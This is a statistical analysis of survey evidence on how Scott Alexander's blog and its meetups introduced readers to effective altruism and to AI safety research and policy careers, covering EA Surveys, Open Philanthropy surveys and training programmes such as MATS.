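| 2019 | 6.8% | 14% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 2020 | about 5% | 16.3% | 12.8% | about 8% |
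| 2022 | 4.4% | 22.6% | 13.5% | – |
| 2024 | 8.4% | 17.9% | 15.8% | about 6.5% |

Three of these figures are estimates. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports only that the blog's and LessWrong's shares had each fallen by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points since 2019. LessWrong's figure for 2024 is an average of its shares among men and women, weighted by how many of each took the survey.

LessWrong was the largest source in 2014, when 39.1% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism there. Its share among new recruits began to fall around 2015, while the blog's began to rise. Rethink Priorities suggested that the movement might still have been recruiting from the "rationalist diaspora", the people who had moved from LessWrong to other sites. If so, the blog may have introduced effective altruism to some readers who would have found it on LessWrong a few years earlier.

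The blog did better in 2017, when it ranked fourth among all sources, ahead of 80,000 Hours. Mulcahy and colleagues warned that the survey might have over-sampled its readers. They also looked separately at 406 respondents who belonged to the movement's main Facebook group and said they had joined in 2016 or 2017. The blog wasn't among these respondents' top five sources, so no more than about 6% can have named it. The sources they named closely matched those that 100 people had given when asking to join the Facebook group. The comparison shows how much the blog's rank depends on whom the survey reaches, though Facebook users may differ from blog readers.

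These shares cover everyone who answered, including people who joined many years earlier. They leave out people the blog introduced who had since lost interest, so a source could introduce many people who soon leave and still have a low share.

### Respondents who came from the blog

The first item in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 360*, in December 2024, was a request for readers who identified as effective altruists to take the survey. The blog brought in 14.6% of respondents, behind only 80,000 Hours (18.5%) and direct emails from the survey team (29.4%).

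Rethink Priorities then recalculated the results without the people who had come from the blog. It is easiest to follow the effect with 1,000 respondents. Of these, 146 came from the blog and 854 from elsewhere, and 84 altogether had first heard of effective altruism through the blog. Among the 854, the share was 4.6%, or about 39 people. The other 45 must therefore be among the 146, which means that about 31% of the people who came from the blog had first heard of the movement there:

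(8.4 − 0.854 × 4.6) ÷ 0.146 ≈ 31

The same calculation for the importance share gives about 76%. So most respondents who came from the blog had first heard of effective altruism elsewhere, but about three in four said the blog helped get them involved.

These percentages are approximate because the 14.6% may cover everyone who took the survey, while each of the other figures may cover only those who answered a particular question. If people from the blog made up 13% of those who answered the first question, the 31% would become 34%, and if they made up 16%, it would become 28%. The importance figure would similarly range from about 71% to 83%, and neither change would alter the overall picture.

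The 4.6% figure overcorrects, because leaving out everyone who came to the survey from the blog also removes people whom the blog did introduce to effective altruism. A reader who discovered the movement through Alexander in 2015, and still reads him, may well see the survey on his blog first. In the example, the exclusion removes 45 of the 84 people who first heard of effective altruism through the blog. When Rethink Priorities did the same for 80,000 Hours in 2020, it called this "an extreme over-correction".

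The 31% is not unusually high either. In 2024, excluding respondents who came from 80,000 Hours reduced that organisation's first-heard share from 15.8% to 11.5%, which implies that about 35% of those respondents had first heard of effective altruism there. But the blog's share is more sensitive to this kind of exclusion, falling by 45% compared with 27% for 80,000 Hours. The order of the smaller sources is therefore uncertain. For example, the blog seems to have overtaken LessWrong in 2024, but might not have done so without the respondents who came from the open thread.

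### Whether the share really rose after 2022

The blog's first-heard share nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, from 4.4% to 8.4%. Most of this increase probably came from advertising.

The 2022 survey opened on 30 October. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (Moss and Sleegers, 2022) asked people who shared the survey to use a special link, so that the team could track where respondents came from. The team's list of sources includes LessWrong, which sent only 27 of the 3,566 respondents, but not the blog. Some of the blog's readers could be among the 141 respondents from "other" sources or the 282 with no recorded source, but a link on the blog that brought in anything like 14.6% of respondents would almost certainly have had its own entry. Alexander therefore seems either not to have advertised the survey or to have sent few people to it.

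If the blog sent nobody to the survey in 2022, that year's 4.4% is most comparable with the 4.6% for 2024, a rise of only 0.2 percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the people who came from the blog in 2024 would have taken the survey anyway. If a fifth of them would have (an invented figure), the comparable share for 2024 would be about 5.5%, a rise of about one percentage point.

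The number of people who named the blog also suggests that little changed. The 2024 survey had far fewer respondents (2,078). If everyone answered the question, about 157 people named it in 2022 and about 175 in 2024, even with the extra advertising.

A sudden influx of new recruits is a much less likely explanation. Suppose that people who joined after the 2022 survey made up a fifth of respondents in 2024 (again an invented figure), and that the blog's share among everyone else was still 4.4%. The blog would then have had to introduce about 24% of the newcomers to bring its overall share to 8.4%. That would make it about as important as 80,000 Hours, which introduced 24.6% of the most recent recruits. Alexander's blog may have become somewhat more important after 2022, but it hardly grew that much.

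However, the 2022 figure may have been too low. A commenter on Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* suspected, with a lot of uncertainty, that readers of LessWrong and the blog spend relatively little time in the places where the team had advertised the survey. If so, the open thread in 2024 partly corrected an old undercount, and the blog's real share could have been well above 4.4% in both years without having risen.

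Advertising in earlier years also makes the long-term trend harder to judge. Whetstone and Hurford thanked Alexander in *EA Survey 2018 Series* for helping to distribute that year's survey, but the blog sent only 143 of the 3,537 respondents, or 4%. If 31% of those 143 had first heard of effective altruism through the blog, as in 2024, removing all 143 would lower the blog's 2018 share from 5% to about 3.9%. This estimate is rough, because the 5% is rounded and the people who came from the blog in 2018 may have been different, but it suggests that the blog's share changed less between 2018 and 2024 than the published figures imply.

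Survey respondents also selected what had most helped them to have an impact in the past year. The blog's share of all the answers selected rose here too, though by less, from 2.3% in 2022 to 4.2% in 2024. Rethink Priorities compared shares of answers because the 2022 survey allowed only three answers per person, while the 2024 survey had no limit.

Advertising could also explain this rise. If the blog had still made up 2.3% of other respondents' answers, it would have had to make up about 15% of the answers from the people it sent. Respondents selected 2.7 answers on average, so roughly 40% of the people from the blog would have had to name it. That seems quite possible, since about 76% of them said it had been important in getting them involved.

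### Why the people it introduced are less engaged

The survey also asks people to rate their own engagement on a five-point scale. People at the third level might listen to a podcast regularly and sometimes think about effective altruism when choosing a job or a charity. People at the fourth level often consider it in such choices, and might have attended a conference or applied for career advice. People at the fifth level are heavily involved, perhaps as employees of an effective altruist organisation. Rethink Priorities counts the top two levels as highly engaged and the other three as less engaged.

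In 2024, 11.9% of less engaged respondents had first heard of the movement through the blog, compared with 5.4% of highly engaged ones. No other source had such a large gap. By these figures, about 35% of the people who first heard of the movement through the blog were highly engaged, compared with about 54% of all respondents. The blog's importance share was also higher among less engaged respondents, at about 31%, than among highly engaged ones, at 20.6%.

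Rethink Priorities has often attributed such gaps to timing. People usually become more involved over several years, so a source that has introduced many people recently will seem to produce less engaged ones. This was a good explanation in 2019, when nearly all of the blog's recruits were recent. Moss also reported that where people first heard of the movement did not significantly predict their engagement in a regression, which can adjust for several differences between people at once. But only about 145 respondents had come through the blog, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest difference.

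Timing is a less convincing explanation for 2024. If recent arrivals were the main reason for the gap between less engaged and highly engaged respondents, 80,000 Hours should have had the larger gap, because it was especially important to the newest recruits. Its gap was much smaller, with a share of 18.2% among the less engaged and 13.9% among the highly engaged.

The open thread probably explains part of the difference. Highly engaged people have many chances to hear about the survey, through emails, groups and the movement's forum. A casual reader of the blog may never see those, but could easily click a link in an open thread. In 2022, when few if any people came to the survey from the blog, less engaged respondents were only slightly more likely than others to have first heard of the movement there, according to Sleegers and Moss. By 2024 they were more than twice as likely. But the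 2019 and 2020 surveys also found significant gaps, so advertising the survey on the blog can't easily explain all of the difference.

The blog may also attract people with a different kind of interest. In 2024, leaving out the respondents who came from the blog reduced the share who considered GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, important from 34.2% to 31.5%, and raised the share for effective altruist groups from 30.6% to 33.4%. By the same arithmetic as before, about half of the people who came from the blog considered GiveWell important, but only about 14% considered a group important. They seem more likely to read and donate than to attend events. Many of them had first heard of effective altruism elsewhere, so they may differ from the people the blog introduced to it.

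The label "less engaged" can be misleading, since it can cover people who give generously but never attend a conference. In 2024, 37.8% of less engaged respondents said giving was their main way of doing good, compared with 17.4% of highly engaged respondents. Highly engaged respondents were much more likely to be working full-time on a problem they considered important.

Rethink Priorities could test these explanations fairly easily by comparing people who joined in the same year, leaving out those who came from the blog, and seeing whether a gap remained. If it did, that would be evidence that the blog introduces a different kind of person.

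Differences in engagement also mean that the blog's true first-heard share could fall outside the range of 4.6% to 8.4%. Less engaged people made up a little under half of respondents, but they are probably a much larger share of all effective altruism sympathisers. If they were 80% of sympathisers (an invented figure), and those who skipped the survey resembled those who took it, the blog's share would be about 10.6%. Including more casual sympathisers would thus raise the number of people the blog introduced but lower their average involvement.

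### Few women, as among the blog's readers

In 2024, 9.9% of men and 3.4% of women had first heard of effective altruism through the blog. Men were also more likely than women to say the blog was important (28.8% compared with 13.1%).

The imbalance seems to come from the readership, since women who read the blog appear roughly as likely as men who read it to become effective altruists. Moss compared the 2019 results with the blog's reader survey, in which 11.1% of respondents were women, and found that slightly more women had come to effective altruism through the blog than this would predict. In 2024, men were 68.8% of respondents and women 26.3%, so women made up about 12% of the men and women whom the blog had introduced, which is also close to 11.1%.

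These figures give some support to the complaint that the blog brings in people who are too alike, but its effect on the whole movement is small. Excluding everyone who first heard of effective altruism through the blog would raise women's share of the 2024 respondents only from 26.3% to about 27.7%. Moss similarly found in 2019 that excluding everyone who came from LessWrong, the blog or a podcast would have raised women's share to only 31%, because few sources had introduced many women.

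Advertising on the blog may have changed the survey's results more than the blog changed the movement itself. Women's share of respondents fell from 29.3% in 2022 to 26.3% in 2024. If 11.1% of the respondents who came from the blog in 2024 were women, as in the older reader survey, women would have been about 28.9% of the other respondents, and the blog respondents would account for nearly all of the fall. The real percentage among blog respondents could be somewhat different, but anyone using the survey to argue that women were leaving effective altruism should check this first.

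### How many people this might be

Rethink Priorities cites estimates from around 2020 of between about 4,700 and 13,000 active effective altruists. Applying the survey percentages, 4.6% to the lower estimate and 8.4% to the higher one, suggests that the blog introduced about 200 to 1,100 of them. Even the top of this range is less than 1% of the blog's roughly 125,000 subscribers. The range excludes people who had drifted away from effective altruism and most of those with only a casual interest.

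Many more people found the blog useful after hearing of effective altruism elsewhere than first heard of it there. The blog was important to 25.4% of respondents, and 8.4% had first heard of effective altruism through it. If about the same people answered both questions, at least 17% called the blog important but had first heard of the movement elsewhere. Excluding respondents from the blog lowers that minimum to about 12%. So the blog probably does more to increase people's interest in effective altruism than to introduce them to it. People who called it important usually named other factors too, and some of them would probably have become involved anyway.

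Neither question distinguishes reading the blog from going to its meetups. A reader who first heard of effective altruism from a stranger at a meetup could reasonably choose the blog, a personal contact or perhaps a local group.

No newer figures seem to be available. In February 2026, Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* still used results from the 2024 survey. The team had planned its next full survey for 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results. The existing figures therefore can't include students who first heard of effective altruism from Alexander's call for college meetups in August 2026. If he advertises the next survey as well, Rethink Priorities will again have to report results without the respondents he sends to make them comparable with those of 2022.

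## Whether readers went on to AI safety research or policy work

A reader can join effective altruism without changing jobs, so the EA Survey can't show how many of the blog's readers went to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy surveyed people much closer to that work in 2020 and 2023. In 2020, fewer than 4% of respondents had first encountered the relevant ideas through the blog. In 2023, 3% listed Alexander's writing among the four biggest influences on their careers. Both figures combine researchers with policy staff and others, and both surveys predate *AI 2027*, so they can't reflect any effect it had.

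### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

The funder wanted to know what had helped promising people get into longtermist work, so that it could make better grants. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, it invited 242 such people to take a survey that ran between September and November 2020, and 217 answered. Each respondent could take $200 or give it to charity. The questions covered their life stories in detail and probably took most people about three hours.

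Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity suggested whom to invite. They were to choose people whose careers they valued highly. As a rough test, an adviser should prefer losing a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to having the person barred from the field. The survey team also preferred people it had become aware of since mid-2017.

In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Rose sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, with separate categories for technical AI work and AI policy. But the published ratings of influences combine all respondents, including people who worked on pandemics or on growing effective altruism. Someone the blog had led to a job running effective altruist conferences would therefore count as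 much as an AI researcher.

### First contact with the ideas

Respondents described in their own words how they had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, and the survey team sorted the answers into categories. Roughly a quarter had heard about them from a friend, partner or relative, the most common route. About 4% had first come across them in a class, usually in philosophy at a university. The blog had introduced fewer people than classes had, at most about eight of the 217.

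In that year's much larger EA Survey, about 5% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through the blog. The difference could easily be due to chance, since 5% of 217 is only about 11 people. Still, the comparison suggests that people with promising careers were no more likely than effective altruists in general to have discovered effective altruism through the blog.

Open Philanthropy's survey question was also slightly broader than the other survey's, covering both effective altruism and related ideas, including rationality and the risk of human extinction. Someone who read LessWrong in 2012 and first saw the words "effective altruism" on Slate Star Codex in 2014 would therefore count towards LessWrong. Because Slate Star Codex grew out of LessWrong, this probably lowered the blog's share more than that of an unrelated source, such as a philosophy class.

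Half the respondents had come across these ideas by about 2015, and some must have done so before Alexander started the blog in 2013. Those respondents couldn't have named it as their introduction, though they may have read it later.

### How the survey scored 34 influences

The team also listed 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, and asked how much each had affected the respondent's ability to do good. It turned the answers into "impact points":

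| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Helped a lot | 10 |
| Helped | 3 |
| Slightly helped | 1 |
| Neutral, or no significant contact | 0 |
| Slightly hindered | −1 |
| Hindered | −3 |
| Hindered a lot | −10 |

In an invented example, ten people rate a blog. Six say it slightly helped them, three say it helped and one says it slightly hindered, so the blog gets 6 + 9 − 1 = 14 points. Three people say a workshop helped them a lot, which is worth ten points each, so the workshop gets 30. The workshop scores more than twice as high, although it helped only a third as many people. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" for at most three influences.

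For some results, the team multiplied each person's points by a weight, a private guess at how much good that person's career would do. If a respondent with a weight of 50 said the blog helped, the blog would get 150 weighted points, while the same answer from someone with a weight of 10 would add 30. The team admitted that these weights were very uncertain, and people who had worked in the field longer tended to get higher ones.

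Rose does not name the blog among the strongest influences, which were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, effective altruist groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on extinction and AI, and Singer is a moral philosopher whose arguments for giving to the poor helped inspire effective altruism. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong matched or beat the strongest influences on some measures but did worse on others.

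An influence outside these groups may still have mattered a lot. The team published only the ten highest scores on each measure because it feared that people would judge low-scoring influences too harshly. The highest-scoring influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, but none received more than 10% of the total, so even they had been important to only some of the respondents.

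The survey also asked an open question that didn't depend on the list, in which respondents thought of everything that had increased the good they expected to do and then picked the four most important things. Many chose a parent, a personality trait or something else unconnected with effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism, CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute ranked third to fifth among the influences the team tracked, but fewer than 16 people mentioned each one. The team found nothing outside its list that many people shared. The closest was another blog, Wait But Why, which was important to only a few.

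People's answers also depended on how the question was asked. Of 50 respondents the team looked at closely, about 20% had named one influence as a top factor in the open question but preferred a different one after seeing the list. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents could see its name, and 13th or 15th when they had to think of it themselves. Because answers changed this much within a few hours, it is hard to say how much credit a blog deserves.

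A larger problem is that nearly all the respondents had gone into AI safety. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about readers who considered the field and then took another job, or whom the rationalists put off. Rose did find that respondents reacted negatively to influences associated with rationalists more often than to other influences, even though some of the rationalist influences had helped many people. If respondents who had stayed felt this way, some of those who left probably felt it more strongly.

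The results are also old. Rose thought that most of the effects took place between 2015 and 2018, when Slate Star Codex was well established but before it became Astral Codex Ten and before the recent boom in AI.

### Alexander's writing in the 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and this time there is a figure for Alexander. Asya Bergal, who makes grants to bring more people into AI safety at the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, published it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organisations, and people early in their careers. They listed the four most important influences on their careers without seeing any suggestions:

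| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruist conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Even if the sample were random, a count of nine people would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1.5% to 5%, so the order of the lower rows means little. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, was also still new in 2023. But Yudkowsky's lead over Alexander is much too large to be chance, at least among the people who took part.

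The sample wasn't random. Bergal warns that the funder found some respondents through the organisations it pays to recruit and train people. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have reminded them of programmes the funder supported. Both probably biased the results towards groups and conferences over a blog. The answers mainly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022.

Few influences can make a respondent's top four. In the 2024 EA Survey, 25.4% of respondents called the blog important, but they could tick as many sources as they liked, and Alexander had sent some of them to the survey. Someone who had read the blog every week for ten years might tick it there but fill all four places here with a partner, a student group, a conference and a first employer. Both results make sense if the blog interested many people in effective altruism but was seldom among the main reasons for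 a career in AI safety or similar work.

Still, even 3% of a small field may matter. MATS put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500 in the winter of 2023–24. If 3% of them would have put Alexander in their top four, that would be about 15 people. This estimate is rough because the survey included many people who weren't technical researchers, and the field has since changed. Some of the 15 would probably have found the work without him, and the estimate leaves out people he influenced who would have ranked him below their top four.

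### What research programmes recorded

More recent evidence comes mostly from programmes that train people for AI safety work. These programmes have a lot of information about their students' education and later jobs, but much less about what first interested them in AI safety.

MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, mostly in Berkeley. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 429 people applied that winter and 63 got in. Almost half of them were students, and 28% had a PhD or were working on one. Asked what they would have done otherwise, 24% expected to do independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% expected to work at a technology company on something other than alignment.

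The headline results do not cover where scholars first heard of AI safety, so they give no share for the blog to compare with Bergal's. The entry requirements suggest that the question would be hard to answer. The ideal applicant already knew as much as a graduate of an introductory alignment course and had done postgraduate-level research. A reader who first met the arguments on the blog would usually have needed several more steps before applying, and would probably remember the later steps better.

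In its early years, MATS relied mostly on word of mouth, chat groups for AI safety, job boards, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to reach applicants, according to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*. It had also begun to advertise more to AI safety student groups. The blog wasn't one of its main channels, but Alexander later advertised the programme there. *MATS*, a page in an index of the blog's posts, lists six posts from November 2023 to March 2026 that mention the programme, and in one of them he calls it a fellowship "I advertised last week". Some readers may therefore have learned about AI safety elsewhere and used the blog only to find an opening, and asking people where they first heard of AI safety would not identify these readers.

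Former scholars often say the programme itself made a difference. In one alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes one former scholar who felt much more "in the alignment world" after taking part, knew more people and was aware of more openings. They thought this had happened more than six months sooner because of MATS.

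BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, followed up 342 people who had taken its alignment course. Only 18 of them were working on AI safety when they started. By early 2024, 123 were working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105. Twenty of those 105 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, but most of the others had at least been considering it. Something earlier must have interested them, and for some it may have been the blog, but the job figures don't show how many.

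Surveys of people already in these circles can have a similar gap. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers both alignment researchers and effective altruists, but almost all the effective altruists in its sample were highly engaged. In the 2024 EA Survey, highly engaged people were the least likely to have come through the blog. A sample like this would miss many readers who might change careers but haven't yet.

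MATS and BlueDot could learn more by asking every applicant where they first heard a serious argument about AI risk and where they saw the application. If they also kept rejected applicants' answers, they could see whether the blog's readers were more or less likely than others to get in.

### How nine people explain their careers

For her 2026 article, Bergal asked nine people whose work she thought valuable how they had come to do it and what had mattered most. She chose them partly to illustrate her case for spending more on recruitment and training, and says they are somewhat cherry-picked. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarised their life stories, but they described the main influences in their own words.

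Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, is the only one who mentions Alexander's blog. At school he read LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky. He didn't expect very powerful AI soon until he came back to the idea through effective altruism around 2020. By then he was doing a physics PhD in Australia and helping to run the University of Queensland's effective altruist group. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to human survival, convinced him that AI was the most pressing of them.

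Kidd then took an introductory course, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations, and joined the MATS pilot. He met experts and funders at a workshop in Berkeley. While still a MATS scholar, he sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and they invited him to help run it.

He ranks seven influences, starting with the university group, *The Precipice* and the workshop. The Harry Potter story comes fourth, and he credits it with leading him to LessWrong, the Sequences "and later ACX". He read the blog after Yudkowsky had caught his interest, and he doesn't credit it with his first exposure, a change of mind, a contact or a job.

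Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, found LessWrong and effective altruism at 14 through the same story. But while at Cambridge, Nanda still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". Friends in the university's effective altruist group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships made it seem like a realistic career. Nanda had similarly told Buck Shlegeris in 2019 that talking to committed effective altruists had recently made the ideas feel much less abstract.

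Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. He talked to Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat, and he thinks he probably wouldn't have his current job without that conversation. Shlegeris had hoped for conversations like this when he toured the blog's meetups, but this one took place among students who had already chosen to study AI safety.

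Others began with a book. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015. Eight years later he joined MATS, where he developed the plans for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, received *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard. He gives much of the credit to students there who believed in him and pushed him to apply for things.

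One passing mention among nine people is weak evidence of how common the blog's influence is. If 3% of people in such jobs would put Alexander in their top four, about three in four random groups of nine would include none of them. People also tend to remember a dramatic conversation better than years of reading, and Kidd might not have mentioned the blog if his list had been shorter.

Eleven other AI safety researchers described their careers in interviews in the early 2020s. All knew at least something about effective altruism or the rationalists. Three said *Superintelligence* was particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named the writing of 80,000 Hours. Alexander's blog does not appear in any of the short published accounts. However, William Saunders, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, had read a lot of early rationalist and effective altruist material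 at university and may have come across the blog that way.

A blog post can start a research career. Ondrej Bajgar, one of the eleven, was studying mathematics when he read Wait But Why's article on AI. He taught himself machine learning, worked on it at IBM, and gradually came to worry that the field was ignoring its long-term effects. He then joined the Future of Humanity Institute and later began a PhD at Oxford. Alexander's essays could have had the same effect on someone, but that effect may take years to show in their job title.

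### Policy work

The evidence on policy is only anecdotal, and none of the policy staff who describe their careers in Bergal's article credits the blog.

Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours by searching for career advice before university. She then argued about AI with friends in Oxford's effective altruist group, who made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner than she otherwise would have. A summer fellowship at GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, helped her get to know people in the field and form her own views.

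Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance and policy for the same funder, credits the same GovAI fellowship and a career grant from that funder with making him useful much faster, though he thinks he would probably have reached the field eventually. Neither he nor Brewer mentions the blog, but this is weak evidence that it played no part, because neither was answering a question about it and both work for an organisation that funds such programmes.

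Bergal's 2023 figures include staff of policy organisations but don't separate them from researchers. Separate figures might not help much, because the numbers could be very small. If a fifth of the 329 respondents had worked on policy (an invented share) and 3% of them had named Alexander, that would be about two people. There seems to be no larger survey that asks policy staff about the blog.

The blog's readers may also have found it harder to move into policy than into research, since so many of them are programmers. In the winter of 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues still listed supporting AI governance mentors as a change for future rounds of MATS, so a reader interested in policy had less reason to apply at the time.

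That may have changed since 2023. Bergal thinks people now more often find AI safety without going through effective altruism first, and lists *AI 2027* among the recent works on AI that have reached many people. According to one reply to her article, people often start useful work within a year of becoming interested. If so, readers who first took AI risk seriously in 2025 because of *AI 2027* could already be working in research or policy, but neither of Open Philanthropy's surveys could have counted them.

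## Whether meetups add anything to reading the blog

No published study has measured whether going to a meetup changes what a reader does next. Surveys of effective altruists suggest that knowing people in these circles matters a good deal, but almost none of that evidence comes from reader meetups. About a quarter of respondents to a question about meetups in the blog's 2025 survey had been to at least one. Researchers could compare them with other readers, but any difference might have existed before the meetup.

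### Readers who were already keen

Meetup attendees could be more likely than other readers to go into AI safety even if the meetups have no influence, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to meet others who do (a selection effect). Suppose that 4% of attendees later work on AI safety, compared with 1% of other readers (both figures are invented). The meetups might have quadrupled the attendees' chances, or the attendees might have been four times as likely to enter the field even if nobody had ever held a meetup.

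The organisers of a 2023 effective altruism conference in Melbourne surveyed attendees before it began, and then surveyed people on the mailing list who hadn't gone. The attendees already knew an average of 12.9 people in the movement well enough to ask a favour, compared with 4.9 for the others. The conference had attracted people who were already much better connected, and a survey taken only afterwards might have credited it with friendships they already had.

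A meetup's contribution depends on what the same person would have done without it. Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, hear about 80,000 Hours from the same stranger at a meetup. Both book a career call, and two years later both work on AI safety.

Ana reads everything Alexander writes about AI and follows his links. If she had stayed at home, she would have found 80,000 Hours within a few months, so the meetup only saved her a little time. Ben reads the blog for its psychiatry and skips the posts on AI. He came to keep a friend company, and if he hadn't met the stranger there, he would still be writing software for an insurance company. Both could truthfully call the meetup important in a survey, even though it made far more difference to Ben.

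Readers like Ana are probably common, because Alexander often links to programmes and other sites. In LessWrong's 2024 community census, about one respondent in six had found the site through a link on the blog. Many other readers fall between Ana and Ben. They may have known about 80,000 Hours for years but book a call only after meeting someone who found it useful. More reading might never have persuaded them, since they already had the information.

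### Evidence that personal contact matters

In the 2024 EA Survey, 60.9% of highly engaged respondents said personal contact with effective altruists had been important in getting them involved, compared with 26.5% of less engaged ones. For effective altruist groups, the figures were 40.5% and 19%. Less engaged respondents were more likely than highly engaged ones to call the blog important.

Personal contact made much less difference as an introduction to the movement. It was how 19.9% of highly engaged respondents first heard of it, compared with 15.6% of less engaged ones. This may be because people often find the ideas by reading, but become heavily involved only after getting to know others who take those ideas seriously. If so, a meetup could be useful to someone who has already read the blog for years.

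But this result is partly built into the survey's definition of engagement. Its examples of considerable engagement include attending a conference and organising a meetup, so it is hard to reach the higher levels without meeting other effective altruists. Highly engaged people were also about twice as likely as less engaged people to call a book important (36.1% compared with 18.3%), nearly the same ratio as for groups. If the figures showed that groups make people more engaged, they would support nearly the same conclusion about books.

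Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people in or near longtermist work allows a more direct comparison between people and reading. On one measure, based on the few largest influences on each respondent, Rose gives the following rough division of credit:

| Kind of influence | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| Organisations | 40% |
| Specific people | 30% |
| Written works | 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10% |

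"Specific people" covers direct contact, such as advice and introductions, but not reading what someone wrote. By this measure, a few individuals had as much influence as whole organisations. Rose warns that the survey had no other measure to test this conclusion.

These figures suggest that conversation mattered more than reading, but not necessarily that meetups did. Respondents gave more credit to written works than to groups and platforms, and some of the platforms were online. But a respondent who met a mentor at a meetup might have credited the mentor and forgotten the meetup, so the 10% could leave out much of what groups did by bringing people together.

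The Melbourne organisers tried to measure change directly by asking the same people the same questions twice, six months apart. Thirty-eight attendees and 40 non-attendees answered both times. Neither group's attitudes or behaviour changed much. The only statistically significant difference between the groups' changes was in donations, and it probably came from the wording of the question. The results are evidence against a large effect on the typical attendee, but they provide little evidence about rare career changes. A later calculation suggested that detecting even a modest average effect would take about 200 people in each group.

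### Why student groups are a poor guide

Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey gave university groups between 65% and 75% of the credit they assigned to effective altruist groups. According to Rose, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received between 44% and 53%, depending on whether the calculation gave extra weight to people with especially promising careers. Respondents named 66 groups, so most received very little.

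Student groups have several advantages over reader meetups for recruiting people. Many recruit deliberately, and they can offer a course, a series of dinners and a private conversation with someone who knows the field. A reader meetup may be an afternoon in a park with no set topic, and many cities have only one or two a year.

Students are also at a better age to change their plans. Open Philanthropy's respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, on average. *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports a mean age of 30.6 among the blog's readers who responded. A 20-year-old can choose a different degree or first job, while a 30-year-old programmer may have to give up a good salary. But the programmer has skills that an AI safety organisation could use immediately, so a meetup that changed fewer minds might still produce useful recruits.

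A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said organising was an important part of how the group affected them, for example because it drew them further into the ideas. The blog's meetups might similarly do more for hosts than for guests. A host has to answer messages from strangers and keep a conversation going, and may end up knowing every interested reader in the city. Nearly 200 people volunteered to host in spring 2026, but there seems to be no record of what past hosts went on to do.

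Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey rated 34 listed influences, one of which was rationalist, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex meetup groups. Open Philanthropy has not published the score for these meetup groups, and Rose left them out of the analysis of effective altruist groups. Rose does not name them among the strongest influences or in the tier just below, so they probably influenced these respondents less overall than effective altruist groups did. That could be because fewer respondents had been to one.

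### What the reader surveys record

Alexander has released individual answers to his reader surveys from 5,048 people in 2017, about 7,000 in 2020 (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2020), and about 5,500 in 2025 (*ACX Survey Results 2025*, 2025). None of the posts announcing these results compares people who attend meetups with other readers.

The surveys do at least show how many respondents had attended. These were the answers in 2022 and 2025:

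| Have you been to an Astral Codex Ten meetup? | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No, and doesn't want to | 32.1% | 30.7% |
| No, but wants to | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| No, doesn't know of one or can't get to one | 19.3% | 18.2% |
| Yes, one | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Yes, a few | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Yes, regularly | 3.4% | 4.4% |

The share of survey respondents who had ever attended a meetup rose from 21.2% to 24.8%. The rise is too large to be chance, but fewer people took the 2025 survey, and casual readers may have been the ones who dropped out. Survey respondents are also keener than most subscribers, so the share among all readers is probably much lower. About 64% of those who had attended rated their enjoyment at four or five out of five, which is encouraging for people who want company but doesn't show whether anyone changed careers.

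In the same survey, 11.9% of respondents identified as effective altruists and another 33.5% "sorta" did. Anyone with the public data could compare these percentages between people who had and hadn't attended a meetup. With roughly 1,400 people in one group and 4,100 in the other, a gap of three percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

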